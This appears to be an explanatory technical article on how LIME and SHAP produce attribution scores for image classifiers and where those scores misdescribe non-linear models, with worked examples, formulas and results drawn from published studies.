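# Limits of LIME and SHAP as explanations for image classifiers

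## How do LIME and SHAP explain what an image classifier decided?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. To explain an image classifier's prediction, both hide parts of the picture, record how the classifier's output changes, and give each part a score, called its attribution. Neither requires access to the classifier's internal workings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP partly as a correction to it. Both remain in wide use. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the LIME paper by January 2025.

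An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class, usually a probability. Each explanation concerns one of these numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's Inception network on a photograph and obtained 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They produced a separate LIME explanation for each of the three classes. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the error understandable.

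People ask for such explanations because a classifier can be accurate on its test images for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. To see whether explanations expose this, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a favourable case for LIME because the fault was a single background cue that filled a large part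 of the picture.

### How LIME works on an image

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version of LIME as implemented in its software package. LIME first divides the image into regions called superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels that cluster together. The resulting superpixels are small and fairly uniform in colour, and a typical photograph yields about a hundred. LIME sets their boundaries once, before the classifier processes any altered image, so the boundaries follow the image's colours regardless of how the classifier behaves.

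LIME then generates random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry per region, where 1 means the region is shown and 0 means it is hidden. In each mask, every region has a 1/2 chance of being shown, independently of the others. A picture with 72 regions, as in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's illustrations, has 2⁷² possible masks, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, so LIME samples only a tiny fraction of them.

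LIME uses each mask to make a perturbed image. It keeps the pixels in shown regions and fills each hidden region with a baseline colour, which is the region's mean colour by default. The user can choose a fixed colour such as black instead, and this choice affects the result. The classifier processes all the perturbed images, and LIME stores its output for the class being explained.

Some perturbed images resemble the original more than others, and LIME gives them more influence through a locality weight. It measures the cosine distance between the mask and the mask of the untouched image, which consists entirely of ones. If a share t of the regions is hidden, this distance works out at 1 − √(1 − t), and the weight is

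π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2h²) ),

where h is the bandwidth, by default 0.25. A mask that hides a tenth of the regions has weight 0.98, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides nine tenths has 0.02. Only the number of hidden regions enters the formula. Their size, their position and their content make no difference to the weight.

Finally LIME fits the surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the classifier near this image. Write zᵢⱼ for the entry of mask i at region j, yᵢ for the classifier's output on perturbed image i, and d for the number of regions. The surrogate predicts β₀ + β₁zᵢ₁ + … + β_d zᵢ_d, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

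Σᵢ πᵢ ( yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ )² + λ‖β‖².

The first term is the surrogate's squared error, weighted by locality. The second discourages large coefficients and is the penalty that turns ordinary least squares into ridge regression. With the default λ = 1 and a thousand masks, the penalty has little effect, and Garreau and Mardaoui set it to zero in their analysis.

The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of region j. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, with many masks and a bandwidth so large that all masks count equally, βⱼ equals the average output with region j shown minus the average output with it hidden. A coefficient of 0.2 then means that showing the region raised the output by 0.2 on average, across pictures in which a random selection of the other regions was hidden.

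The user normally sees the original picture, marked to show the five regions with the highest positive weights. LIME's documentation confirms this default and the others, and lists two more outputs of the calculation that the marked picture doesn't show. One is the surrogate's prediction for the original image, which the user can compare with the classifier's real output. The other is R², a common measure of local fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

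The published LIME method and the package differ in several details, which matters when comparing results. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly chose how many regions to keep and then which ones, greyed out the others, and suggested Euclidean distance for images. They limited the explanation to K regions, ten in the guitar example. They selected these regions with the Lasso (a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero), then fitted their weights by least squares. Explaining one Inception prediction took them about ten minutes. The package's settings have become the usual reference point. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) still describes quickshift, mean-colour replacement and ridge regression as the defaults, typically with 1,000 perturbed images per explanation.

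### Shapley values

SHAP is based on the game theory problem of how to divide a joint payoff among the players who cooperated to earn it. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. For an image, the regions are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff.

The calculation needs a value function v, which specifies what to use as the classifier's output when only the regions in a set S are known. For the full set, v is the classifier's output on the original picture. For smaller sets, v can be defined in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. They approximate it by replacing the unknown features with average values, which is accurate if the features are independent and the model is linear. For images, the practical equivalent is to cover the unknown regions with a baseline, as LIME does.

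Now reveal the regions one at a time, in some order, starting from the baseline image. Each region changes the output by some amount when its turn comes. The Shapley value of a region is the average of that change over all possible orders. Many orders put the same set of regions ahead of region i, and grouping them gives the usual formula,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

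where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the regions of S come before region i. The second is the change that region i then makes.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, state the axioms that single out this way of dividing the payoff:

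- Symmetry: if two regions add the same amount to every set of other regions, they receive the same value.
- Dummy: a region that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, receives zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each region's value is the sum of its values under those two.

The values must also add up to the whole payoff, a property called completeness. For a classifier, this means that the attributions sum to the output for the original image minus the output for the baseline image. No other rule has all of these properties.

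Lundberg and Lee adapted this result to explanations. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, an additive model with one contribution per region. They showed that only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form that meets three requirements. "Local accuracy" is another name for completeness. "Missingness" requires that a feature absent from the original input has no attribution. "Consistency" requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its attribution does not fall. However, the theorem holds for a given way of turning masks into images, so it determines how to divide the changes in output among the regions but not which baseline to measure them against.

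### A classifier for which the scores work

A hypothetical wolf classifier receives a picture with just two regions, the animal's head and the snow. Its output is 0.1 for the baseline image. Showing the head adds 0.5 to the output, and showing the snow adds 0.3.

| Head | Snow | Output for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 |
| shown | hidden | 0.6 |
| hidden | shown | 0.4 |
| shown | shown | 0.9 |

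The head and the snow can be added in two orders. The head raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6 if it comes first and from 0.4 to 0.9 if it comes second. The change is 0.5 both times, so the head's Shapley value is 0.5. The snow adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the outputs for the original image (0.9) and the baseline image (0.1).

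LIME gives almost the same attributions. The surrogate 0.1 + 0.5 × head + 0.3 × snow reproduces all four outputs exactly, so least squares selects it whatever the locality weights are. The default ridge penalty then shifts each attribution by less than 0.01.

For this classifier, the baseline output and the two attribution scores are enough to reconstruct the whole table. "The snow contributed 0.3" means that covering the snow lowers the output by 0.3, whether or not the head is visible. The averaging in the Shapley formula makes no difference here because the values being averaged are all the same.

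### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

The two methods are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee asked whether LIME's regression could yield Shapley values, and found that with LIME's own settings it does not. They described those settings as heuristic choices and proved which ones would do the job. The ridge penalty has to go, and the weight of a mask that shows s of the d regions has to be

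π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s regions. Regression with these weights is KernelSHAP. Its coefficients are the Shapley values.

When s = 0 or s = d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so in effect the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on the baseline image and the original image. This is how completeness enters the regression. The software can impose these two conditions directly to avoid handling infinite numbers. In the wolf example, the conditions fix φ₀ = 0.1 and require the two attributions to sum to 0.8. The two remaining masks each have weight 1/2, and the best fit to their outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 gives attributions of 0.5 for the head and 0.3 for the snow.

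With more regions the two sets of weights look very different. For ten regions, the formulas give each mask the following weight:

| Regions shown | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Only the proportions within each column matter. LIME's weights fall steadily as the image loses regions, consistent with its emphasis on staying close to the original. KernelSHAP's weights are high at both ends and low in the middle. With ten regions, a mask that shows one counts 70 times as much as a mask that shows five. This is because Shapley values average over every order in which the regions can be revealed. A region is equally likely to come first, fifth or last, so every stage of the reveal has the same total influence on its Shapley value. There are 252 ways to show five regions out of ten but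 only ten ways to show one, so each mask that shows one region has to count for more.

KernelSHAP therefore gives a nearly blank image with one visible patch as much weight as a nearly intact one, so it is not local in LIME's sense. If the classifier's output is a plain sum of the regions' contributions, this makes no difference, because any positive weights recover the same coefficients. On other classifiers, LIME and KernelSHAP can give different attributions for the same image, regions and baseline, even when neither contains an error.

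### What the shap package does with images

According to SHAP's documentation, the main interface of the shap package picks an algorithm to suit the model and the "masker", the function that hides parts of the input. For images, a comment in the sample code for SHAP's *image plot* gives the Partition explainer as the default, so a user who runs the package on a photograph will not normally get KernelSHAP. The user has to choose whether the image masker hides regions with a blur, one of two kinds of inpainting (filling a gap from the surrounding pixels) or a fixed value.

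*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Partition explainer divides an image into rectangles. The explainer halves the image along its longer side, then halves the halves, and could continue down to single pixels, but it has a limited number of classifier runs. At each step it splits the rectangle with the highest total attribution. When the runs are used up, every pixel in an undivided rectangle receives an equal share of that rectangle's score. The result has fine detail where the scores are high and coarse blocks elsewhere. LIME's regions follow the outlines of objects more closely, but LIME keeps them even if the first division was poor, whereas the Partition explainer refines its rectangles as it goes. However, a rectangle with one strongly positive half and one strongly negative half can have a total near zero, so the explainer may never split it.

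The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. If an image is cut into quarters, the ordinary Shapley value of the top-left quarter averages its effect over all eight combinations of the other three quarters being shown or hidden. The Owen value uses only four of these, because the neighbouring quarter in the same half can vary on its own but the two quarters in the opposite half are always shown or hidden together. This saves many classifier runs. The SHAP documentation notes that Owen values and ordinary Shapley values are equal for linear models. For a deep network, the two can differ, and a patch's attribution can then depend on where the image was cut.

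SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* demonstrates the method on a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. It recommends 300 to 500 classifier runs per image and shows a quick example with 100 and a detailed one with 5,000. In the map for a bird that the network labels "American egret", the neck region stands out, and the accompanying text attributes the label to a bump over the neck. The scores show only that filling in the neck region lowered the output for "American egret", not whether the bump, the colour or the outline was responsible.

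Both methods therefore reduce a great deal of classifier behaviour to a short list of numbers through three simplifications. First, they fit a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Second, they draw all their evidence from altered versions of one image, with patches covered or filled in. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a rule that no combination of shown and hidden regions can express. Third, they give each region a single additive score, even where the output depends on several regions appearing together.

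## When does a linear approximation misdescribe a non-linear classifier?

LIME's linear surrogate fits an image classifier inaccurately only when the classifier's response to masks is not a sum over regions, meaning that the effect of showing one region depends on which others are visible. Image classifiers are also non-linear in their pixels, so their output does not change in proportion to pixel values and their decision boundary (the surface separating inputs that get different labels) can bend. This alone does not make the surrogate inaccurate, because LIME fits it to masks and not to pixel values.

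Suppose a classifier squares the average brightness of each region and adds up the squares. Its decision boundary is curved, but a linear surrogate fits its scores on masked images perfectly. A mask either keeps a region or replaces it with a baseline, so each square takes only two values, and the difference between them is that region's attribution. The perfect fit gives no information about what would happen if a region became half as bright, because no mask produces that image.

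A linear surrogate can also fit poorly when a classifier is additive except for its last step. Many classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it into a probability with an S-shaped function, such as 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a wolf classifier gives the baseline image a raw score of −2, and the head and the snow each add 4. The table compares its probabilities with those of the best linear surrogate, fitted with equal weight on all four masks.

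| Head | Snow | Raw score | Probability of "wolf" | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | −2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| shown | hidden | 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| hidden | shown | 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| shown | shown | 6 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The surrogate gives each of the two regions an attribution of 0.44, but whichever region appears first adds 0.76 to the probability and the other adds only 0.12, because the probability is already close to 1. For the original picture, the surrogate predicts 1.16, which is impossible for a probability. R² is still 0.79, so a fairly high R² does not rule out an error of this size. A surrogate fitted to the raw scores would have been exact. Some failures of the linear approximation therefore come from the choice of output, and a user with access to the raw scores can avoid them.

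Ribeiro and colleagues warned about classifiers that are highly non-linear even near the image. They suggested estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the perturbed samples and giving the user that estimate. The same estimate could help to choose between types of surrogate, but they left this to future work because linear explanations had worked well for the models in their experiments.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

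LIME's masks are random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of masks grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values, and they found a formula for those values. This makes it possible to study the errors of the linear form separately from sampling noise. Write f for the classifier's output on a random perturbed image, π for the locality weight, zⱼ for the mask entry of region j and E for the average over all masks. The limit is

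βⱼ = [ σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ E(πzₖf) ] / c,

where the sum runs over the regions other than j, and the constants σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and c depend only on the number of regions and the bandwidth.

As the bandwidth grows, every locality weight approaches 1, σ₁ approaches −1/2, σ₂ approaches 1, σ₃ approaches 0 and c approaches 1/4. What remains is 4 × [E(zⱼf) − E(f)/2]. Since region j is visible in half of the masks, E(zⱼf) is half the average output with region j shown, and the formula becomes

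βⱼ = 2 × ( E[f | j shown] − E[f] ).

Because E[f] lies midway between the averages with region j shown and hidden, this is the same difference as in the previous section.

The formula also shows how much information LIME discards. A picture with d regions has 2ᵈ masks, and the surrogate reduces the classifier's outputs on them to d + 1 numbers. Garreau and Mardaoui note that this reduction is linear, so the explanation of a sum of two classifiers is the sum of their explanations. Adding a component whose explanation is zero therefore changes a classifier's behaviour but not its attributions.

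The additive wolf classifier from the previous section has outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It becomes non-linear if its output rises by 0.1 when the head and the snow are both shown or both hidden, and falls by 0.1 when only one is shown. The outputs are then 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0. With equal weights, a linear approximation still attributes 0.5 to the head and 0.3 to the snow. But covering the snow now lowers the output by 0.5 if the head is visible and by 0.1 if it isn't, instead of by 0.3 in both cases. The two explanations look identical on the marked picture, and only the R² differs, falling from 1 to 0.89.

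For a classifier that is linear in its pixels, the result is reassuring. If the output is a sum of pixel values xᵤ multiplied by weights λᵤ, Garreau and Mardaoui show that

βⱼ = Σᵤ λᵤ × (pixel u in the image − pixel u in the baseline),

where u runs over the pixels of region j. This is exactly the change in output when the region replaces its baseline, and it does not depend on the bandwidth. They tested the formula on a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, using a linear function whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. One region in that corner had an attribution of zero despite its large weights, because its pixels were all black and the baseline was black too. LIME's default baseline can have a similar effect. If a linear model gives the same weight to every pixel in a region, replacing the region with its mean colour leaves the output unchanged, and the attribution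 is zero however large the weight is.

### A detector that needs every part of a shape

Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a shape detector, a classifier whose response to masks is far from additive. It takes a greyscale picture and outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the picture contains the shape, the baseline is black and the shape extends over p regions. Hiding any of these regions darkens part of the shape, so the output is 1 only if all p are visible. The shape therefore affects LIME's result only through the number of regions it touches.

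The wide-bandwidth formula gives the attributions directly. All p regions are visible in a share 1/2ᵖ of the masks, so this is the average output. Among masks that show one particular region of the shape, the other p − 1 are all visible in a share 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. The attribution is therefore

βⱼ = 2 × (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹

for each region that holds part of the shape, and zero for every other region. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on an MNIST digit with five runs of 1,000 masks, and the measured coefficients were close to the predicted ones.

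The surrogate's R² under equally weighted masks follows in three steps:

- The output is 1 with probability 1/2ᵖ and otherwise 0, so its variance is (1/2ᵖ)(1 − 1/2ᵖ).
- Mask entries are independent, with variance 1/4 each, so the variance of the surrogate's predictions is p × (1/2ᵖ⁻¹)² × 1/4 = p/4ᵖ.
- R² is the second variance divided by the first, which simplifies to p/(2ᵖ − 1).

At the average mask, where every entry is 1/2, the surrogate equals the average output, 1/2ᵖ. Raising the p relevant entries to 1 adds p × 1/2 × 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ = p/2ᵖ. The surrogate therefore predicts (p + 1)/2ᵖ for the original picture, while the detector's real output is 1.

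| Regions holding the shape | Attribution of each | R² | Surrogate's prediction for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LIME still identifies the right regions in every row. The regions of the shape have equal positive attributions and all the others have none, which is why Garreau and Mardaoui regard the result as favourable to LIME. They describe the importance as evenly divided among the relevant regions. That is true of the proportions, but the total shrinks as well. Two regions share a total of 1, five share 0.31 and ten share 0.02. (Shapley values, which must sum to the full change in output, would be 1/p each.)

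The size of the attributions is therefore misleading, even though their order is correct. With five regions, an attribution of 0.06 suggests that each region matters only slightly, but hiding any one of them in the original picture lowers the output from 1 to 0. A low R² indicates that the surrogate fits poorly, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that the highlighted regions are wrong. The ranking is also reliable only with enough masks. With ten regions, only one mask in 1,024 shows the whole shape, so a default run of 1,000 will contain about one such mask, and sampling noise can determine the ranking.

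All rows of the table can describe the same detector and the same picture, because p depends on how the segmentation algorithm divides the shape. The surrogate fits the detector perfectly if the whole shape lies in one region, but accounts for 16% of the variance if the algorithm cuts the shape into five. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that when a shape crosses from one region into a second, the attribution halves, even if only a tiny part of the shape lies in the second region. Smaller regions locate evidence more precisely but also make a single object part more likely to span several of them.

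Rescaling the detector's output cannot repair this linear fit, although using raw scores did repair the fit for the wolf classifier. The detector gives the same output whether one region of the shape is missing or all of them are, and any rescaling leaves those outputs equal.

### How closely LIME matches a linear approximation of real networks

Garreau and Mardaoui tested whether the formula for linear models is informative about trained networks, which are neither linear functions nor simple shape detectors. They replaced each network with a linear approximation, calculated the attributions that LIME would give to the approximation, and compared these with LIME's attributions for the network itself.

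To build a linear approximation, Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the network's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes, at 20 points on a straight path between the original picture and the baseline. They didn't use the gradient at the original picture alone because it can be close to zero when the network is very confident, and it may differ greatly from the gradients at the altered pictures. Multiplying a pixel's average gradient by the difference between its original and baseline values gives its integrated gradient, which is also used as an explanation by itself. The linear formula then predicts that a region's LIME attribution will be the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

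They took 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and 1,000 larger photographs from the 2017 ImageNet challenge. For each image, they compared the five regions with the highest positive scores under each method, then did the same for the top ten. The figures are average Jaccard indices, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Classifier | Images | Layers | Accuracy | Top 5 | Top 10 |
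|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

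An index of 0.35 means that two sets of five regions typically share two or three. The index expected by chance with 60 regions is only 0.05. Garreau and Mardaoui add that when the two methods picked different regions, those regions were often close together. The attribution values differed considerably even when the sets overlapped.

Agreement falls as the networks get deeper, as expected if deeper networks are further from linear. The CIFAR-10 rows are better evidence for this because they all use the same images. The ImageNet rows differ from the CIFAR-10 rows in image size and segmentation settings as well as in network, so depth may not explain the whole drop.

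The index measures agreement between LIME and integrated gradients, neither of which is a standard of correctness. Both could highlight the same wrong regions, and when they disagree, LIME may be the better one. For example, the shape detector's output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at almost every point on the path and its integrated gradients are zero too, while LIME finds the shape. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also have step-like outputs, and Garreau and Mardaoui say the link between the two methods disappears for these models.

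### Lines fitted to a curved boundary

The best-known illustration of LIME's difficulties with non-linearity, a straight line drawn through a curved boundary, comes from data with a few numerical features. LIME handles such tabular data differently from images. It draws sample points across the range of the whole dataset and gives more weight to those near the point being explained.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on 1,000 points that form two interlocking half-moons. They trained a random forest to separate the moons and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points in different parts of the plane. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but the lines LIME fitted at the three points had similar slopes. Each line matched the overall division between the moons more closely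 than it matched the boundary near its point.

Laugel and colleagues drew new points in a small circle around each explained point and scored how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's labels there, with 1 as a perfect score. LIME averaged 0.89 with its default settings and 0.96 with a narrower weighting. Laugel and colleagues' own method, which samples around the nearest point with the opposite label, averaged 0.97. On a credit dataset, the three scores were 0.67, 0.70 and 0.85, so sampling near the boundary improved the score much more than the slight gain from narrowing the weights.

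The half-moon lines therefore failed mostly because LIME had fitted them to the wrong part of the plane. A short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, and a straight line was adequate on this data once the samples came from the right place. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which introduces a software toolbox for examining models, contains a similar example. An almost vertical line would have approximated the boundary well near the chosen point, but the distribution of the data tilted the fitted line, and a decision tree fitted better.

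This remedy only partly works for images. A mask cannot hide a tenth of a region, so the closest altered copies are those with one whole region missing. For the shape detector, using only the original and these copies would make the linear fit exact, with an attribution of 1 for each region of the shape. But the attributions would then describe the effect of removing a single region from an otherwise intact picture, whereas LIME's default masks hide about half of the regions.

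Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that even when the model is linear, the gap between tabular LIME's prediction and the model's output at the explained point usually does not shrink to zero with many samples. Non-linearity cannot cause this error, and the result does not show that linear surrogates are inaccurate in general. The error arises because tabular LIME divides each feature's range into bins and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the explained point. The surrogate therefore treats all values outside that bin as the same, although the model responds to them differently.

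LIME can seriously misdescribe even a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg used a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂, so its two features have equal and opposite effects. The surrogate's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at one bandwidth the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They suspect that explanations of more complicated models would be worse. Image LIME does not lose information this way, because each region is either exactly the original or exactly the baseline. A linear surrogate therefore reproduces a linear image classifier without error.

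### Does a richer surrogate solve the problem?

If a linear surrogate is too simple, LIME can use a more flexible one. Its framework allows any surrogate that people can understand, and researchers have tried several.

A quadratic surrogate adds a term for every pair of regions, which contributes only when both are visible. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists a method of this type, Q-LIME, among the variants of LIME. The shape detector gives an idea of how far quadratic terms can help. Write sⱼ = 1 if region j is shown and −1 if it is hidden. The detector's output is then the product of the p factors (1 + sⱼ)/2. Multiplying it out gives 2ᵖ terms with equal coefficients, one for each subset of the p regions. Apart from the constant, each term accounts for an equal share of the variance. A linear surrogate captures the p terms that involve one region, which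 confirms the earlier result of p/(2ᵖ − 1). A quadratic surrogate also captures the p(p − 1)/2 terms that involve two, so its R² is

p(p + 1) / [2(2ᵖ − 1)].

Adding a term for each pair of regions raises R² from 0.67 to 1 for a shape in two regions, from 0.43 to 0.86 for three, from 0.16 to 0.48 for five, and only from 0.01 to 0.05 for ten. These terms also make the explanation long. A picture with 72 regions has 2,556 pairs, more than twice the number of perturbed images in a default run, so the data cannot determine all the coefficients unless the method discards most pairs or penalises them heavily. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) also notes that quadratic models can improve fidelity but may be harder to interpret.

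Shrestha and colleagues replace LIME's linear surrogate with splines, which consist of straight pieces joined at bends and can also multiply pieces together. They tested the method on five tabular datasets with three types of classifier, and the surrogate's typical prediction error was on average 64.8% smaller than LIME's. But the method also draws its samples from a tighter neighbourhood than LIME does, as does LEMON, an earlier method with a linear surrogate. LEMON's errors were 47% smaller than LIME's, and the splines' were 32% smaller than LEMON's, so most of the improvement over LIME was achieved with a linear surrogate.

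The bends in a spline would not help with image masks, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1 and a straight line can pass through any two points. Only products of the spline's pieces, which represent regions acting together, could improve on LIME's surrogate, but using them would again require choosing among thousands of combinations.

Decision trees suit masks better than linear models do because each branch can test whether a certain region is visible. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a single tree to several classes, so that a user does not have to reconcile separate explanations that may contradict each other. A large enough tree can match a classifier exactly on every mask, but this can require up to 2ᵈ leaves (end points), one for each mask, where d is the number of regions.

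The size of an exact tree depends on the classifier. For the shape detector, an easily read tree with p + 1 leaves is enough, because it can check the shape's regions one at a time and output 0 as soon as one is missing. For an additive classifier whose regions all make different contributions, the output can differ for every mask, so with ten regions an exact tree may need 1,024 leaves, while a linear surrogate needs 11 numbers. A tree can therefore be a much worse choice than a linear model when the classifier is additive.

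Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the tree's abrupt yes-or-no branches with gradual ones. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples, convert it into a small neural network with the same structure, and train this network to follow the classifier more closely. They used this method to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The table gives the R² and stability of each surrogate on four of these datasets. Stability is the average similarity of explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the scores keep the same proportions.

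| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, and much better on California Housing. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate was clearly the best of the three, as expected if the network's response there was close to a sum. Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals stored as tables of pixel values, is the closest of the eight to image classification. There the neural tree left 42% of the variance unexplained, and its explanations varied much more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the variation to the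 surrogate's greater expressive power and argue that it may help to find a more faithful explanation. However, someone who runs the method once cannot tell which explanation they have received. The experiments did not include ordinary photographs, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos leave images to future work.

They also maintain that a neural tree remains readable because a user can trace a path from root to leaf. But when the branches are gradual, every leaf contributes to the prediction, so no single path accounts for all of it. In their analysis of how smoothly explanations change, they reduce the tree to its gradient, which has one number per feature. Shrestha and colleagues' method similarly adds up the contributions of the spline pieces to score features or combinations of features. The reported fidelity is for the complete surrogate, so an R² of 0.96 for a neural tree does not mean that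 a list of feature scores derived from it describes the classifier equally well.

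## How local and how repeatable are random perturbations?

Any type of surrogate can only describe how the classifier behaves on LIME's randomly perturbed images. These images may differ too much from the original for the explanation to be local, and a second run may produce a different explanation.

### Why random masks are rarely close to the original

LIME hides each of an image's d regions independently with probability 1/2. On average, half of the regions are hidden, and the standard deviation of the hidden share is 1/(2√d), so the share stays closer to one half when there are more regions.

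A picture with 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ masks, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Only 2,369,936 of them hide five regions or fewer, so the chance of drawing one is about 2 in a billion. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of regions.

| Regions | Standard deviation of the hidden share | Chance that at most a tenth are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1 in 93 |
| 20 | 11% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 | 7% | 2 in a billion |
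| 100 | 5% | 1.5 in 10¹⁷ |
| 200 | 3.5% | 1 in 10³³ |

With 50 regions, 97% of random masks hide between 18 and 32 of them. Among 1,000 random masks, the one that hides the fewest regions typically hides about 14. The LIME package also includes the original image as a sample, but in a normal run every other sample is missing more than a quarter of its regions.

The locality weight cannot make up for this, because it only changes the influence of samples LIME has already drawn. Under the default formula, a mask that hides 18 of 50 regions has weight 0.73 and one that hides 32 has weight 0.28. Nearly all samples fall within this range, so their weights are within a factor of three of each other, and the attributions describe a region's effect in images that are about half hidden.

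The probability h of hiding each region doesn't change a region's average effect on an additive classifier, but it does for the shape detector from the previous section, which outputs 1 only if every region of a shape is visible. If the shape covers p regions, the average effect of showing one of its regions is (1 − h)ᵖ⁻¹. For a shape in five regions, this is 0.06 when h is 1/2 and 0.66 when h is 1/10. Both averages are correct, but only the second comes from pictures that look much like the original.

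### When the perturbed images all get the same output

If a classifier no longer recognises an object once half of the picture is hidden, nearly all its outputs will be close to zero and the regression will have almost no variation to explain. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* with a photograph that a network labelled "hyena" with 99.46% probability. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions and ran LIME ten times on each version, with 1,000 masks per run. With 50 regions, the outputs varied enough for the averaged attributions to pick out part of the image. As the number of regions rose, the outputs varied less, and the attributions became very small and nearly uniform.

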